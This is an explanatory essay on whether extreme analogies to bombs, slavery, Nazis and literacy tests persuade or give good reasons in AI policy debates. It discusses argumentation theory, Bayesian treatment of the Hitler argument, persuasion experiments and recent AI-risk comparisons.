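# Do extreme historical and moral analogies persuade in debates about AI and technology policy?

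## What is an extreme analogy, and what would it mean for one to work?

An extreme analogy compares the subject of a debate to a recognised symbol of evil or catastrophe, such as slavery, the Holocaust or the atomic bomb. Advocates have long used such comparisons in disputes over war, abortion and the treatment of animals, and they now use them about artificial intelligence (AI). Political scientists, psychologists and scholars of argument have each gathered some evidence on whether these comparisons help the advocates' cause.

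In an invented exchange, a legislative committee is hearing testimony on a bill that would require companies to get a licence before publishing the weights of a very capable AI model. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. An engineer objects that publication helps researchers. A witness who supports the bill answers, "So would publishing working designs for hydrogen bombs." The engineer protests that the witness has likened programmers to arms smugglers, and the committee spends the next ten minutes debating whether the comparison was fair.

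Here the release of model weights is the target, the thing under dispute. The hydrogen bomb is the source case, the better-known thing the witness compares it to.

### The form of the argument

Spelled out, an argument by analogy runs like this:

1. The source case has feature F and deserves verdict V.
2. The target also has feature F.
3. So the target deserves V.

For the witness, F might be "one misuse could kill a great many people, and nobody can take the information back", and V might be "the state should control who gets it". The witness stated neither, so the engineer could assume a different F, criminal intent, and take offence.

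The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a looser version, in which the source resembles the target in some known respects and has a further feature, so we conclude that the target has that feature or a similar one. The premises support the conclusion but don't guarantee it, because two similar things can still differ in the way that matters.

A milder case makes the weak points easier to see. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* (2024), a post by the pseudonymous writer utilistrutil, examines the argument that governments should regulate AI because they regulate cigarettes, and AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good. An opponent can deny that governments are right to regulate cigarettes, perhaps because smokers die younger and so cost taxpayers less overall, even though they cost more to treat in any given year. Or the opponent can attack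 the likeness. Cigarettes are addictive and tobacco companies lied to the public for years, so perhaps those facts justify the rules and don't apply to AI. The defender then has to argue that neither fact is essential, and that something else justifies regulation, such as a danger to which people cannot meaningfully consent. The two are now arguing about F itself, and if they settle it, they can apply it directly to AI without the comparison to cigarettes.

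When the source case is extreme, the verdict on it is hard to dispute, since almost nobody will defend slavery or a free trade in hydrogen bombs. Listeners who object will doubt the likeness instead, and they will doubt it more than with cigarettes because the two cases look so different. Some find the comparison outrageous. Whether the likeness holds depends on whether F really is the reason for the verdict on the source case.

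### Five uses of an extreme comparison

Speakers reach for the same source cases to do quite different jobs:

- Predicting an outcome: what followed then will follow now. "Reactors sold for peaceful use helped states build bombs, and chips sold for peaceful use will help them build AI weapons."
- Passing a moral verdict: both cases share the feature that makes one of them wrong. "If an AI system can suffer, owning it is slavery."
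- Reducing a principle to absurdity: the opponent's principle would also allow something nobody accepts. "If the state may never restrict information, it may not restrict bomb designs."
- Tainting by association: bad people favoured it, so it is bad. "The Nazis loved registers too", said of a bill that would make AI developers register.
- Describing vividly: the speaker wants colour and offers no reason. "That data centre is our Chernobyl", said by a neighbour who is tired of the noise.

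Waller's *Classifying and Analyzing Analogies* (2001) distinguishes analogies that support a prediction from analogies that support a moral verdict. In an example of the first kind, Alice and Barbara are friends who share tastes in food, films and poems, so Alice infers that Barbara will like a novelist whom Alice likes. If Barbara hates the book, Alice is surprised, but Barbara has made no mistake. The example of the second kind is a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which kidnappers connect you to a dying violinist who needs your kidneys for about nine months. Most people agree that nobody may force you to stay connected, and Thomson concludes that nobody may force a woman who is pregnant from rape to carry the pregnancy. Waller sets out the reasoning in four steps: we agree about one case; the most plausible reason for our agreement is some principle; the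 principle also covers the disputed case; so consistency requires the same verdict there. A listener who accepts the violinist verdict but rejects Thomson's conclusion has to name a relevant difference between the cases or admit to a contradiction.

The philosopher Trudy Govier objects that people can often see that two cases are alike without being able to state the principle that connects them, and can judge the argument by comparing the cases directly. Waller answers that this works only until someone claims that a difference matters and someone else denies it. Then they must either try to state the principle or keep asserting their intuitions.

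Listeners easily mistake a reductio ad absurdum, the third use in the list, for a moral verdict. In an example from Waller that comes close to a reductio, a vegetarian asks whether stronger and smarter extraterrestrials would be entitled to slaughter humans as a delicacy. If the meat-eater's principle is that the strong and clever may eat the weak and stupid, the answer has to be yes. The vegetarian need not think that eating a chicken is as bad as eating a person, because the absurd case only has to fall under the principle. The witness's remark about hydrogen bombs makes good sense as the same kind of argument. "It helps researchers" cannot be a sufficient reason to publish something, since it would also justify publishing bomb designs. On that reading, the witness never claimed that AI models are as dangerous as bombs, though the engineer heard that claim and many in the room probably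 did too.

Tainting by association goes wrong for a simpler reason, because the shared trait is no part of what made the other case evil. Hitler's avoidance of meat, for example, is no argument against vegetarianism. This move is usually called reductio ad Hitlerum, a term the political philosopher Leo Strauss coined in the 1950s. Comparing a constitution that puts one leader above the law with the Nazi state is different, since unchecked personal rule was part of what made that state what it was.

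Waller's example of vivid description comes from Samuel Johnson, who compared testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the strength of the person drawing it, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which flies as hard when a child shoots it. The image makes the distinction clear to people who already accept it, but it gives others no reason to accept it. Liao (2024), in *The Distinctiveness Problem of Analogical Arguments*, also separates the argumentative function of analogies from their explanatory and descriptive ones. These categories are not sharply divided, and Walton and Hyra (2018), in *Analogical Arguments in Persuasive and Deliberative Contexts*, survey the scholarship and find little agreement on whether figurative analogies can also be arguments. Speakers in real debates mix the uses, sometimes in one sentence.

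### Why one audience finds a comparison extreme and another finds it apt

An analogy is extreme when it invokes a symbol of evil or catastrophe that is far graver than the case under discussion first appears to be. Comparing one genocide with another is not extreme in this sense, because both cases are plainly grave.

How wide the gap looks depends on what the listener already thinks of the target. Someone who believes that advanced AI could end human life sees little distance between releasing a powerful model and releasing a bomb design, while someone who uses AI to tidy up emails finds the comparison ridiculous. The two may agree about bombs, but they disagree about AI, which is what the argument was supposed to settle. The comparison will therefore tend to seem fair to people already close to its conclusion. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) cites research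 from Chile that hints at this. Likening police brutality to repression under the dictator Augusto Pinochet raised support for police reform only among people already inclined to favour it, such as those on the left.

Audiences also differ in which historical events they find relevant. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Americans argued over whether the Second World War or Vietnam was the better guide to Iraq. *Historical Analogies, Generational Effects, and Attitudes Toward War* (Schuman and Rieger, 1992) used that dispute to study differences between generations. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has drawn his comparisons from the history of the country he was addressing, and Anil Menon and colleagues based the survey experiments in *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) on those speeches.

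### What "work" can mean

Walton and Hyra relay a distinction between good analogies and effective ones, in which a fallacious comparison is still effective if the audience accepts the claim because of it. But "effective" covers several outcomes, and a remark can achieve one while failing at another.

The most obvious outcome is changed opinion, meaning that people who heard the witness favour the bill more than they otherwise would have. If they favour it less, researchers call this a boomerang effect.

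Many studies measure rated persuasiveness, or how convincing people say a message is, which is easier than measuring whether it changes their views. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments on AI-written messages, warns that readers can rate a message as very persuasive and keep their own view unchanged. A high rating for the hydrogen bomb remark might therefore come mostly from people who already supported the bill and enjoyed hearing it. Still, ratings can be informative. In *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021) showed British respondents pairs of political arguments, asked which was more persuasive, and then tested arguments on different people to see whether their stated attitudes moved. The ratings strongly predicted the direction and size of the movement. This is the right kind of check for choosing between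 two remarks because it tests whether the better-rated argument also changes more minds.

Speaker judgement, meaning how likeable, competent, honest or fair the audience finds the speaker, is another separate matter. In the experiments of Blair and colleagues, Americans read about a president who justified a foreign policy decision with a historical analogy. The analogy raised the share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points, and the share who credited the president with qualities such as competence and knowledge of history by a larger 14.2 points. An audience could also come to support the witness's bill while thinking less of the witness.

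An extreme analogy could also work by attracting attention. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's total effect depends on how many people see it as well as how far it moves each of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) adds that online content varies far more in exposure than in its effect per exposure. For example, a careful statement that reaches 1,000 people and wins over 5 in every 100 would gain 50 supporters, while an inflammatory clip that reaches 20,000 and wins over 1 in 100 would gain 200. If the clip instead lost 1 in 100, it would lose 200 supporters.

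The last outcome is action by people who already agree. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk with British adults about real petitions. They did not test analogies, but they measured both opinion and action, which few studies do. In their second experiment, a conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. Across the eight persuasion strategies they tried, a strategy's effect on opinion was only weakly correlated with its effect on signing (0.18, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Opinion changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, and signing rose mostly among people who had. An extreme comparison could in principle move supporters to act without changing any opponent's mind.

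### Compared with what?

Much of the evidence on these outcomes comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the texts. Because each result measures one text's effect relative to another's, readers need to know what both groups read.

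Blair and colleagues show how much this matters. One of their scenarios is set in 2030: China invades Taiwan and the US president proposes a strong military response. Some respondents read only that, while others also read the president's reason, a comparison with the Munich Agreement of 1938, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia and was followed by further conquests. The 7.4-point gain, or about seven more people in every hundred, pools this scenario with the study's others and is measured against respondents who read no reason at all.

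So a further study added two groups. One read that the president had a gut feeling that China had expansionist goals and that taking Taiwan would embolden it. The other read the same judgement from experts in the Defense and State Departments. The Munich analogy did better than the president's gut feeling, and the researchers could not detect a difference between it and the expert advice, though with 1,469 people spread over the conditions, they could have missed a small one. The journal version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), also concludes that historical analogies move the public no more than other rational justifications do.

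An analogy's measured effect depends on the comparison condition, which can be silence, the same point put literally, or a different reason altogether. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 per cent of listeners back the licensing bill when they hear nothing, 46 per cent when they hear about hydrogen bombs, and 50 per cent when they hear "once the weights are out, nobody can take them back". The analogy gains six percentage points over silence, but a witness with time for only one sentence would gain four more by using the sentence about weights.

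Blumenau and Lauderdale criticize almost all the experiments they reviewed for comparing a text that contains a rhetorical device with one that lacks it, which cannot show how devices rank against each other. Their own study compared 336 arguments with one another, using 14 rhetorical elements across 12 British policy issues. On average, appeals to authority were among the most persuasive. Personal attacks and arguments that relied on metaphor and imagery were the least persuasive, a discouraging result for vivid comparisons. But the averages differed only modestly, and arguments of the same type varied far more from one another. One experiment with one analogy on one issue is therefore weak evidence about analogies in general. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such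 as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses, and also found that the choice made little difference on average.

An average can also hide opposite effects in different groups. If the hydrogen bomb remark raises support by ten points among people who already worry about AI and lowers it by ten among an equal number who do not, the average effect will be zero. Researchers have to ask participants about their views on AI before showing them anything, then report each group's results separately, to distinguish this from a remark that nobody noticed.

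## When does an extreme analogy give a good reason?

If the remark about hydrogen bombs won over half the committee, that would show it was persuasive, but not whether it gave them a good reason. Psychologists who study persuasion usually identify "strong" arguments by asking a test group which ones seem strong. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, objects that this shows what the group thinks, not whether the group is right. Some reasons are worse than others regardless of how people feel about them. For example, that a candidate has six letters in her name is a worse reason to vote for her than that she has already done well in office.

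An analogy gives a good reason when the two cases share the feature that justifies the verdict on the source case, and no difference between them undermines that justification. Extreme analogies can meet this standard, but it is unusually hard to tell whether they do.

### Questions to put to any analogy

The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, catalogued more than 60 common patterns of argument in a 2008 handbook, *Argumentation Schemes*. Each pattern comes with critical questions that a listener can put to the speaker. The ones for analogy amount to these:

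1. Does the source case deserve the verdict?
2. Does the target resemble it in the respect the speaker cites?
3. Do the two differ in some way that matters to the verdict?
4. Does some other case resemble the source in the same respect and yet deserve the opposite verdict?

Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy, argues that a good analogy must meet two conditions. The shared feature must be clearly connected to the conclusion in the source case, and there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target case, with no critical difference that would break it. Even many similarities give little support if none of them is relevant to the conclusion.

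The witness's remark does fairly well on some of these questions and badly on others. Nobody disputes the verdict on bomb designs. The likeness holds in part, since nobody can recall published weights or a published design, but the engineer can dispute the factual claim that one misuse of this model could kill a great many people. One difference favors publishing the weights, since people use published models for translation and writing software, while a working bomb design has almost no use except making bombs. Another favors withholding them, since a bomb builder also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments guard, whereas someone who has the weights needs only computers. For the fourth question, the engineer might bring up the genome of the smallpox virus, which scientists published in the 1990s. Nobody can recall that either, and it might help someone kill a great many people.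 If publishing it was right, those two features aren't enough to justify withholding the weights, but if it was a mistake, the witness has another example.

Extreme analogies can be ambiguous in a way that mild ones mostly aren't. Slave owners bought and sold people, forced them to work, beat them, broke up their families and justified all of it by race. Any one of these would be enough to condemn slavery, so a listener can be certain that slavery was wrong without knowing which of these wrongs the speaker thinks the other case shares. Govier's view that people can often judge a likeness directly, without stating a principle, is least convincing here, because people who look directly at slavery find so much to object to.

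The remedy is to take features away and see whether the verdict stays. Consider the claim "If an AI system can suffer, owning it is slavery." Imagine a slave owner who never beats anyone, provides good food and keeps families together. Most people still condemn that owner, so owning a person is wrong apart from the cruelty, and the advocate has good grounds for picking ownership out. But people also own dogs, dogs can suffer, and most people see nothing wrong with keeping one. So the capacity to suffer can't be all that makes ownership wrong. An advocate who wants to keep the comparison has to name something else that enslaved people had and dogs lack, such as plans for their own lives, and then show that the AI system has it. (Or the advocate can conclude that nobody should own dogs, and some people do.)

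### Why a reductio needs an extreme case

An opponent faced with a reductio ad absurdum must either give up the principle or accept what it implies in the absurd case. Hahn suspects that all rational argument rests on this kind of consistency. She proposes that a reason is relevant to a claim to the extent that accepting the reason without changing your view of the claim would mean contradicting yourself.

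The argument fails if the opponent accepts the verdict, which philosophers call biting the bullet, so speakers choose extreme cases. Suppose someone holds that the state may never restrict information. If you reply that company directors would then be free to sell secret financial results to stock traders, a committed libertarian will say they should be. If you reply that anyone would be free to publish designs for hydrogen bombs, very few people will accept that.

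The case has to be unacceptable, but it need not be terrible. Publishing patients' medical records would also help researchers. A witness who pointed this out would have refuted "publish whatever helps researchers" as thoroughly as the witness who talked about hydrogen bombs, and the engineer would not have heard an accusation.

Even a perfect reductio refutes only the principle as stated. The engineer can revise it to say that whatever helps researchers should be published unless it would make mass killing much easier. The bomb case doesn't count against that version, so the committee still has to ask what the model can do. The witness has answered one argument against the bill but has not yet given one for it.

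The reductio also works only against someone who holds the principle. The engineer may have meant that helping researchers is one consideration to weigh against others. If so, bomb designs are no counterexample, because the danger of publishing them plainly outweighs any help to research. Speakers who use absurd cases often respond as if a reason were meant to settle the question when it was offered only as a point in favour.

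### Comparing and equating

The engineer complained that the witness had likened programmers to arms smugglers. An extreme comparison often doesn't equate the two things, though that is the usual objection to it. Two things can share a feature to different degrees, and two wrongs can differ in seriousness. Someone who lies to a friend to get out of dinner and a salesman who lies to sell a widow worthless bonds are both deceiving somebody, but saying so doesn't imply that the lies are equally bad.

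How dangerous the model must be for the analogy to hold depends, though, on what the speaker wants done about it. If the verdict on bomb designs is that the state should have some say over who gets them, the same verdict can apply to a model far less dangerous than a bomb, as long as it is dangerous enough to justify some say. If the verdict is that anyone who publishes them should spend thirty years in prison, the model has to be about as dangerous as a bomb, because only great danger justifies so heavy a penalty. Critics can fairly accuse a speaker of equating the two cases if the speaker borrows the remedy as well as the principle. The accusation is unfair to a speaker making a reductio, who compares the cases because the opponent's own principle covers both.

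In *Florida v. Bostick* (1991), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which police officers boarded long-distance buses and asked passengers they didn't suspect of anything for permission to search their bags. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, quoted a Florida judge's reminder that the state was not Hitler's Berlin or Stalin's Moscow. Neither judge needed to think Florida's police were as bad as the Gestapo to make that comparison. Letting officers question any traveller at will is part of what makes a police state, and the bus searches shared that feature. The passengers' legal right to refuse was a difference that might defeat the comparison, so the justices were right to argue about whether that difference was real. The majority held that the encounter could be lawful if a reasonable passenger would have felt free to say no. Marshall answered that passengers on a bus, with officers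 standing over them, do not feel free.

Offended listeners can still fairly reply that the speaker chose the source case. Many things share the feature, so listeners reasonably assume that a speaker who picks the Holocaust over duller examples means something by it. The speaker can foresee that the audience will hear an accusation. If the accusation then helps, because listeners recoil from the target or opponents go quiet for fear of looking like apologists, the speaker has benefited from a claim they never had to defend. Explaining afterwards that they "only compared the structure" doesn't undo that benefit. Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, argues that biases, especially unconscious ones, can make an irrelevant personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. A moral charge against a policy may well keep influencing listeners in the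 same way.

The Dutch theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst drew up ten rules for discussions that aim to resolve a disagreement. One of them forbids attributing to opponents an unstated premise they did not imply, or denying an unstated premise of one's own. The engineer breaks this rule by saying "you called us smugglers" if the witness implied nothing of the kind. If the witness did imply it, the witness breaks the rule by denying it.

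One way to test an extreme analogy is to replace the extreme case with an ordinary one that has the same feature. If the argument still works, as the witness's does when medical records replace bombs, the speaker didn't need the atrocity and listeners may fairly ask why it was included. If the argument fails, perhaps it needed a verdict that nobody could accept, or perhaps only the horror made it persuasive. Invented cases such as Thomson's violinist and Waller's hungry extraterrestrials are as outlandish as anything in history, but they mostly avoid the problem because nobody has ever done those things, so nobody in the audience feels accused of taking part.

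Some speakers do mean to equate AI with the thing they compare it to. Someone who believes that advanced AI could kill everyone thinks the hydrogen bomb is, if anything, too mild a comparison. That person should say so and defend the claim, and can't then complain when the committee asks for evidence about how dangerous AI is.

### Licensing AI developers and literacy tests for voters

Imagine that an opponent of the bill now tells the committee, "Licensing AI developers is like literacy tests for voters."

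From 1890 onwards, several Southern US states required would-be voters to read or explain a passage to a local registrar's satisfaction. The registrar chose the passage and judged the answer. Registrars gave white applicants easy passages or let them through with little or no scrutiny, and they failed Black applicants, including schoolteachers and professors. Congress suspended the tests across most of the South in the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and later banned them nationwide.

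These tests had several faults, and the opponent hasn't said which ones the bill shares. Requiring a test can't be the fault in itself, because pilots and surgeons have to pass tests and hardly anybody objects.

The registrar's discretion is a better candidate. In *Louisiana v. United States* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Louisiana's test because it left a citizen's vote to the whim of a registrar. To judge how objectionable such discretion is by itself, we need a case that involves neither voting nor racial exclusion, such as North Carolina's dental board. Most of its members were practising dentists, and when other businesses began to whiten teeth for less money, the board ordered them to stop. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to exempt the board from federal competition law. It is objectionable for people with a stake in keeping others out to control who gets in and use that power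 to exclude them. But this is a far smaller wrong than the literacy tests, and it calls for a different remedy. The sensible response is to change who makes these decisions and how they make them, and hardly anyone concluded that states should stop licensing dentists.

Many people would condemn the literacy tests even if every registrar had been scrupulously fair. Some senior judges did regard the abuse as the whole legal problem in 1959, when the Supreme Court ruled that a literacy test applied evenly to everyone was constitutional. Those who would condemn a fair test think that the vote belongs to every adult citizen, and that people whom the schools have failed need it at least as much as anyone. People who lose the vote also lose the ordinary means of getting it back, since they can't vote out the legislators who disenfranchised them. So the civic right justifies much of the verdict even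 without dishonest registrars. The purpose of excluding Black citizens would also be enough to condemn the tests on its own.

The bill has neither of those features. If an AI company fails to get a licence, its owners can still vote, and the company still has its lawyers and lobbyists. Nothing in the bill is meant to shut a race out of the industry. The state also has a reason to screen developers that it never had for screening voters, because one developer's mistake could injure thousands of strangers.

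The opponent can best restore the civic right to the analogy by appealing to free speech. A US federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, so a developer can argue that requiring a licence to publish means requiring a licence to speak. It is less clear how far this protection covers model weights, because people write and read source code to exchange ideas, and nobody reads weights that way. Even if the argument succeeds, it makes the two cases more alike but not equivalent, because governments restrict some kinds of publication but are not supposed to restrict any citizen's vote.

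The objection is still right that officials who rule on licence applications can favour their friends and shut out their rivals, and that they can do so more easily if the criteria are vague and nobody reviews a refusal. The committee can check whether the bill sets out the criteria, requires the agency to give reasons by a deadline, and lets applicants appeal to a court. It can also check whether employees of the biggest AI companies sit on the licensing board. If the bill does well on these points, little remains of the objection. Otherwise the committee should amend the bill, or vote it down if it can't. Comparing the agency to the dental board would have raised the same questions with less shouting. The dental board is also the closer case, because one obvious danger in licensing an industry is that established firms will use the licence against newcomers.

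The literacy tests are a good counterexample, though, if a supporter of the bill argues that competent developers have nothing to fear from a test of competence. Professors failed the literacy tests despite their competence, because the registrar decided who passed. This is a reductio, so someone can make it without believing that software companies have suffered anything like what Black Southerners did.

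### "Hitler was in favour of it"

Strauss coined the term "reductio ad Hitlerum" in *Natural Right and History* (1953) while warning against that kind of argument. He was criticising the sociologist Max Weber, who held that reason cannot decide between ultimate values. Strauss thought that this led to nihilism, and he remarked that anyone who followed the idea to its end would reach a point where Hitler's shadow fell across the scene. But he added that a view is not refuted by the fact that Hitler shared it. The name is a pun on reductio ad absurdum, but the two arguments have little else in common. A proper reductio depends on what a principle implies, and Hitler's agreement with a principle doesn't show what it implies.

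*The Hitler Card*, from Fallacy Files, distinguishes attacking an idea because the Nazis held it from attacking a person or group by linking them to the Nazis. Some comparisons with the Nazis do neither. Before the Second World War, Dutch towns kept thorough administrative registers of their residents, including each person's religion, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. This is a good reason to oppose a new government database of citizens' religions, because the registers were part of how the killing worked, and any later government would inherit the new database just as the occupiers took over the old one. "The Nazis loved registers too" gives almost no reason to oppose a register of AI developers, because a list of companies that train large models would not help anyone hunt down a minority.

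In the remaining cases, no one can point to any such mechanism, and the speaker can cite only the fact that Hitler approved. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem*, treat that fact as evidence, which may be strong or weak. Evidence doesn't have to be a cause. Hahn gives the example of shoe size, which predicts reading ability because both vary with age, even though having big feet doesn't make anyone read better. In the same way, Hitler's support could be a sign that a policy is bad without making it bad.

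Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. For this argument it runs:

P(bad | backed) = P(backed | bad) × P(bad) ÷ [P(backed | bad) × P(bad) + P(backed | good) × P(good)]

P(bad), the prior, is the probability that the policy is bad before you learn that Hitler backed it, and P(bad | backed) is the probability afterward. P(backed | bad) is the share of bad policies that he backed, and P(backed | good) is the share of good policies that he backed.

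Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 of 1,000 policies are bad, and that Hitler backed 60 per cent of the bad ones and 50 per cent of the good ones. He then backed 180 bad policies and 350 good ones, or 530 in total. The chance that a policy he backed is bad is 180 in 530, or about 34 per cent. Learning that he backed a policy should therefore raise your estimate of the chance that it is bad from 30 to 34 per cent.

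Suppose instead that Hitler backed 60 per cent of the bad policies and only 15 per cent of the good ones. His list then has 180 bad policies and 105 good ones, so the probability that a policy on it is bad is 180 in 285, or 63 per cent. The probability has more than doubled because he backed fewer good policies, while the number of bad policies he backed stayed the same.

The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the ratio between the two shares, called the likelihood ratio. It is 60 to 50, or 1.2, in the first calculation and 60 to 15, or 4, in the second. When the ratio is 1, Hitler's support is no evidence, however many terrible things he also supported. Speakers who play the Hitler card remind the audience that he backed bad things but leave out how often he backed things that any government backs, such as roads and fire brigades.

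His support should also carry much less weight with a listener who knows what the policy contains. Reading a bill is enough to tell you that stripping a minority of its citizenship is bad or that requiring smoke alarms isn't, and learning who else liked the idea adds almost nothing. The argument is most useful to people who know almost nothing about the policy and can't find out more.

Fallacy Files quotes Godwin's law, Mike Godwin's observation that as an online discussion grows longer, the probability of a Nazi comparison approaches one. This is another reason for caution, because if people make the comparison whatever the topic, hearing it tells you nothing about the topic.

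### What ordinary people make of the Hitler argument

Harris and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether people weigh the argument in roughly this way. In two of them, participants stated their own probabilities. The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate from these how convincing each participant should find the argument, then compared the results with the participants' ratings. In the third, the researchers supplied the frequencies, much as in the calculation with 1,000 policies, so the predictions did not depend on what participants already believed about Hitler. The ratings matched the predictions well. The researchers describe the evidence as parameter-free, meaning that they had no numbers they could adjust afterwards to make the theory fit the ratings.

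Participants found "Hitler did it" more or less convincing depending on how well they thought it separated bad policies from good ones. They evidently neither accepted it as decisive nor dismissed it as a fallacy, which is a more intelligent response than many handbooks of fallacies recommend.

The match shows that people's judgements fitted their own assumptions, but those assumptions may be false. Hahn notes that probability theory, like logic, can't establish whether your premises are true. Most of us know a lot about Hitler's crimes and very little about his government's routine business, so we probably overestimate the ratio. Someone who overestimates it will reach the wrong answer even if their reasoning is sound. The third experiment avoids this problem by providing the numbers, but nobody in a real debate has a list of Hitler's policies sorted into good and bad.

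Madsen, one of the three researchers, later applied a related method to living politicians in *Trump supported it?!* (2016). The participants were 252 American voters, more than half of them Democrats, recruited in the summer of 2015. They read short dialogues in which one person had "no idea whether this policy is good or bad" and the other either argued that it was good because a named presidential candidate had publicly supported it, or brought up the candidate's attack on it. They then estimated how likely the policy was to be good. Separately, they rated each candidate's trustworthiness and political expertise, and estimated how often politicians with various combinations of those qualities would support good and bad policies.

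On average, participants rated Donald Trump's trustworthiness at 18 out of 100 and his expertise at 20. They thought that a politician with neither quality would support a good policy about 18 per cent of the time and a bad one about 71 per cent. By Bayes' rule, these averages imply that Trump's support should lower the chance that a policy is good from 50 per cent to 31. The participants' average answer was 31.4. It was 65 when Bernie Sanders supported the policy and 63.5 when Trump attacked it. Across candidates, the calculated values accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the average answers. For individuals, they accounted for 46 per cent of the variation when a candidate supported the policy and 32 per cent when a candidate attacked it.

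So guilt by association can work with any politician an audience distrusts. That politician's endorsement can make a policy less appealing, and the size of the effect depends on what the audience already believes about the politician. Participants rated their own party's candidates more highly, so a mostly Republican sample would presumably have given different results for Trump and Sanders. Hitler is useful to speakers because almost every audience agrees about him.

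Madsen's participants knew nothing about the policy except who supported or attacked it, and their starting belief was assumed to be 50 per cent. Madsen reports that Harris and colleagues used the same figure. In a real dispute, legislators and voters usually know roughly what a bill would do and already have a view of it, so a rational listener among them should change their opinion much less. Whether Nazi comparisons shift opinion on real issues is a question for other experiments.

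### Breaking the rules of discussion

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst judge such moves by another standard. Their theory, pragma-dialectics, describes an ideal discussion in which people try to settle a disagreement on its merits, and it defines a fallacy as a breach of that discussion's rules. The first rule is that neither party may prevent the other from advancing or questioning a view. Somebody who answers the engineer with "Goebbels talked like that" is trying to disqualify him from speaking, which breaks this rule whatever the probabilities are. "The Nazis loved registers too" attacks the bill, not its sponsors, so the objection would be that the speaker has broken another rule, which forbids defending a position with something irrelevant to it.

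Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, reason that if people use the rules of pragma-dialectics to evaluate arguments, an argument that breaks one should not change their beliefs. Van Eemeren and his colleagues had run experiments on how reasonable people find personal attacks, and the results seemed to support the theory. But people can find a remark unreasonable and still change their minds because of it, so Bhatia and Oaksford adapted one of those experiments to measure how much beliefs changed. They found that people were extremely sensitive to whether an attack was relevant to the truth of the claim, and concluded that pragma-dialectics cannot explain their results. They studied personal attacks in general, not comparisons to Hitler, but Harris and colleagues treat the Hitler argument as a special case of the personal attack.

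Hahn's more basic objection is that pragma-dialecticians have cause and effect the wrong way round. They say that "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a bad argument because the speaker has illegitimately shifted the burden of proof. Yet the argument looks just as weak to someone who reads it outside any discussion. And "this drug is safe, because clinical trials found no side effects" has the same form but can be a good argument if the trials were large and careful. Hahn concludes that a speaker who offers a poor argument may be shifting the burden unfairly, but we have to know that the argument is poor before we can say so.

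Hahn seems right about what makes a reason good or bad. The rules are still useful for deciding whether to give a reason at all, because a fact can be evidence and still do a discussion more harm than good. Courts already exclude some relevant evidence. A judge may tell jurors to disregard a witness's past bad character because the evidence broke the rules, although a history of lying plainly bears on whether someone is lying now. If mentioning Hitler produces a four-point shift but also starts a ten-minute quarrel about who called whom a Nazi, the speaker would have done better to leave it out. A committee chair can't repair the damage by striking the remark from the record. Bhatia and Oaksford think it highly unlikely that people can stop relevant evidence from influencing them, even in a courtroom, so a rule against such remarks works only if it keeps speakers from making them.

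## Which extreme analogies are used in disputes about AI and technology?

People who want AI restricted tend to compare it to nuclear weapons, pandemics and the tobacco industry. Their opponents accuse them of murder or censorship, or call them Luddites. People also invoke slavery and colonialism, mostly in arguments about who owns and profits from AI systems.

### Comparisons in favour of restriction

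In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The statement ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war but doesn't liken it to either, so no signatory has to show that a language model resembles a virus or a warhead. Dangers that work differently can deserve the same attention because each could kill most people. The probability is still open to dispute, and the statement gives no reason to think it is high. A reader who puts the chance of extinction from AI near zero will reject the ranking without finding the comparison offensive or even unfair.

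Earlier that month Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had gone further, proposing that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Their analogy is meant to support a remedy as well as a level of concern, so it requires a closer resemblance between AI and nuclear technology. Inspectors can keep track of uranium because it is scarce and enriching it takes large plants. The closest equivalent in AI is the computing power used to train the largest models, which the OpenAI leaders suggested tracking. Nothing comparable limits the spread of a finished model, because anyone who has the weights can copy them onto a few hard drives.

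Comparisons with tobacco usually concern the companies more than the product. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that AI companies could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers and kept quiet about them. The shared feature would be concealment, for which the natural remedy is disclosure, whether or not AI turns out to be as deadly as smoking. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, makes an independent comparison between the way technology companies pay for university research and the way tobacco companies once did.

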